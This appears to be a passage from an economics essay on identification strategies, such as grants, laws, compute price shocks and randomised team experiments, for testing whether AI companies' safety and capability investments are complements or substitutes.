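A *safety grant* gives the clearest test, but it has to be large relative to the company's spending. According to figures that Epoch AI cites, Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion and an operating loss, before some costs, of $5.2 billion in 2025. That implies spending of about $9.7 billion, so even a grant at the top of the usual range for the UK's Alignment Project would be about 0.01% of that. An effect would be easier to detect at smaller companies. If a fund scores its applicants, a researcher could compare companies just above the cut-off with those just below, since they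 are likely to be similar in management and funding. The grant must also pay for work the company had not already planned.

A *dated legal duty* is useful only if it forces some companies to do more. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says several recent US state laws require companies to describe and publish their safety practices. Those duties might raise safety investment through public pressure, or only lead to more documents. A legal minimum for testing or staffing would be more informative. Companies that already exceeded it could serve as a comparison group, although they may differ from the rest in other ways. The researcher should also start measuring before the law takes effect, because companies may prepare early.

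A change in the *price of compute* is easy to observe but harder to interpret. If all compute becomes more expensive and safety investment rises, capability and safety investment cannot be complements. But if both fall, they could be either complements or mild substitutes. A price change that affects only the chips for very large training runs would distinguish these cases, because it acts like a tax on capability. A price rise caused by a factory accident would be a suitable test, but one caused by a surge in demand for AI would not, because the surge would also raise the return to capability.

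An *internal reallocation* is the hardest case, because the company itself decides when to make it. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some frontier training and added this monitoring. Safety compute rose while some capability work stopped. That could suggest substitution, but the company could also have done both because it had become more worried about risk, and a fixed stock of chips would force a trade-off even between complements.

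In Gan's model, taking the extra compute for safety work from customers leaves the arrival dates of new capabilities unchanged, while taking it from capability research delays them. If a real company took the compute from customers, a later change in its capability budget would be more informative about complementarity than a cut made to free compute for the safety work. The researcher would have to follow that budget until the company could buy more chips, and compare it with plans from before the reallocation.

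A release standard can cause the opposite error. If the standard is binding, as OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests, extra safety work may raise capability investment even if the two are substitutes in the company's payoff. A regulator who only wants to predict the effect of a similar grant could still use the observed response, as long as the standard stayed in place.

Rivals make poor comparison groups because they also respond when one company's incentives change. In one case of the earlier two-company example, A's own investments were complements, and a safety subsidy to A raised its capability by 0.33 and its rival's by 0.42. A researcher who subtracted the rival's change from A's would get about −0.08 and wrongly conclude that A's investments were substitutes.

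Even without such responses, five companies are too few for a convincing comparison of one event. If a randomly chosen company receives a grant and then increases its capability investment more than the other four, the chance of that result would be one in five even if the grant had no effect. If two receive grants and show the two largest increases, the chance is still one in ten. Researchers would need repeated events, or experiments inside a company.

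A company with 20 product teams could randomly choose ten to receive extra safety researchers, then record how much compute each team requests for capability work. If safety and capability investment are complements, the chosen teams should request more than the others. Choosing at random would prevent the best-managed teams from receiving all the help. The company would have to record the requests before dividing up its chips, because after that, one team's larger allocation could come from another team's share.
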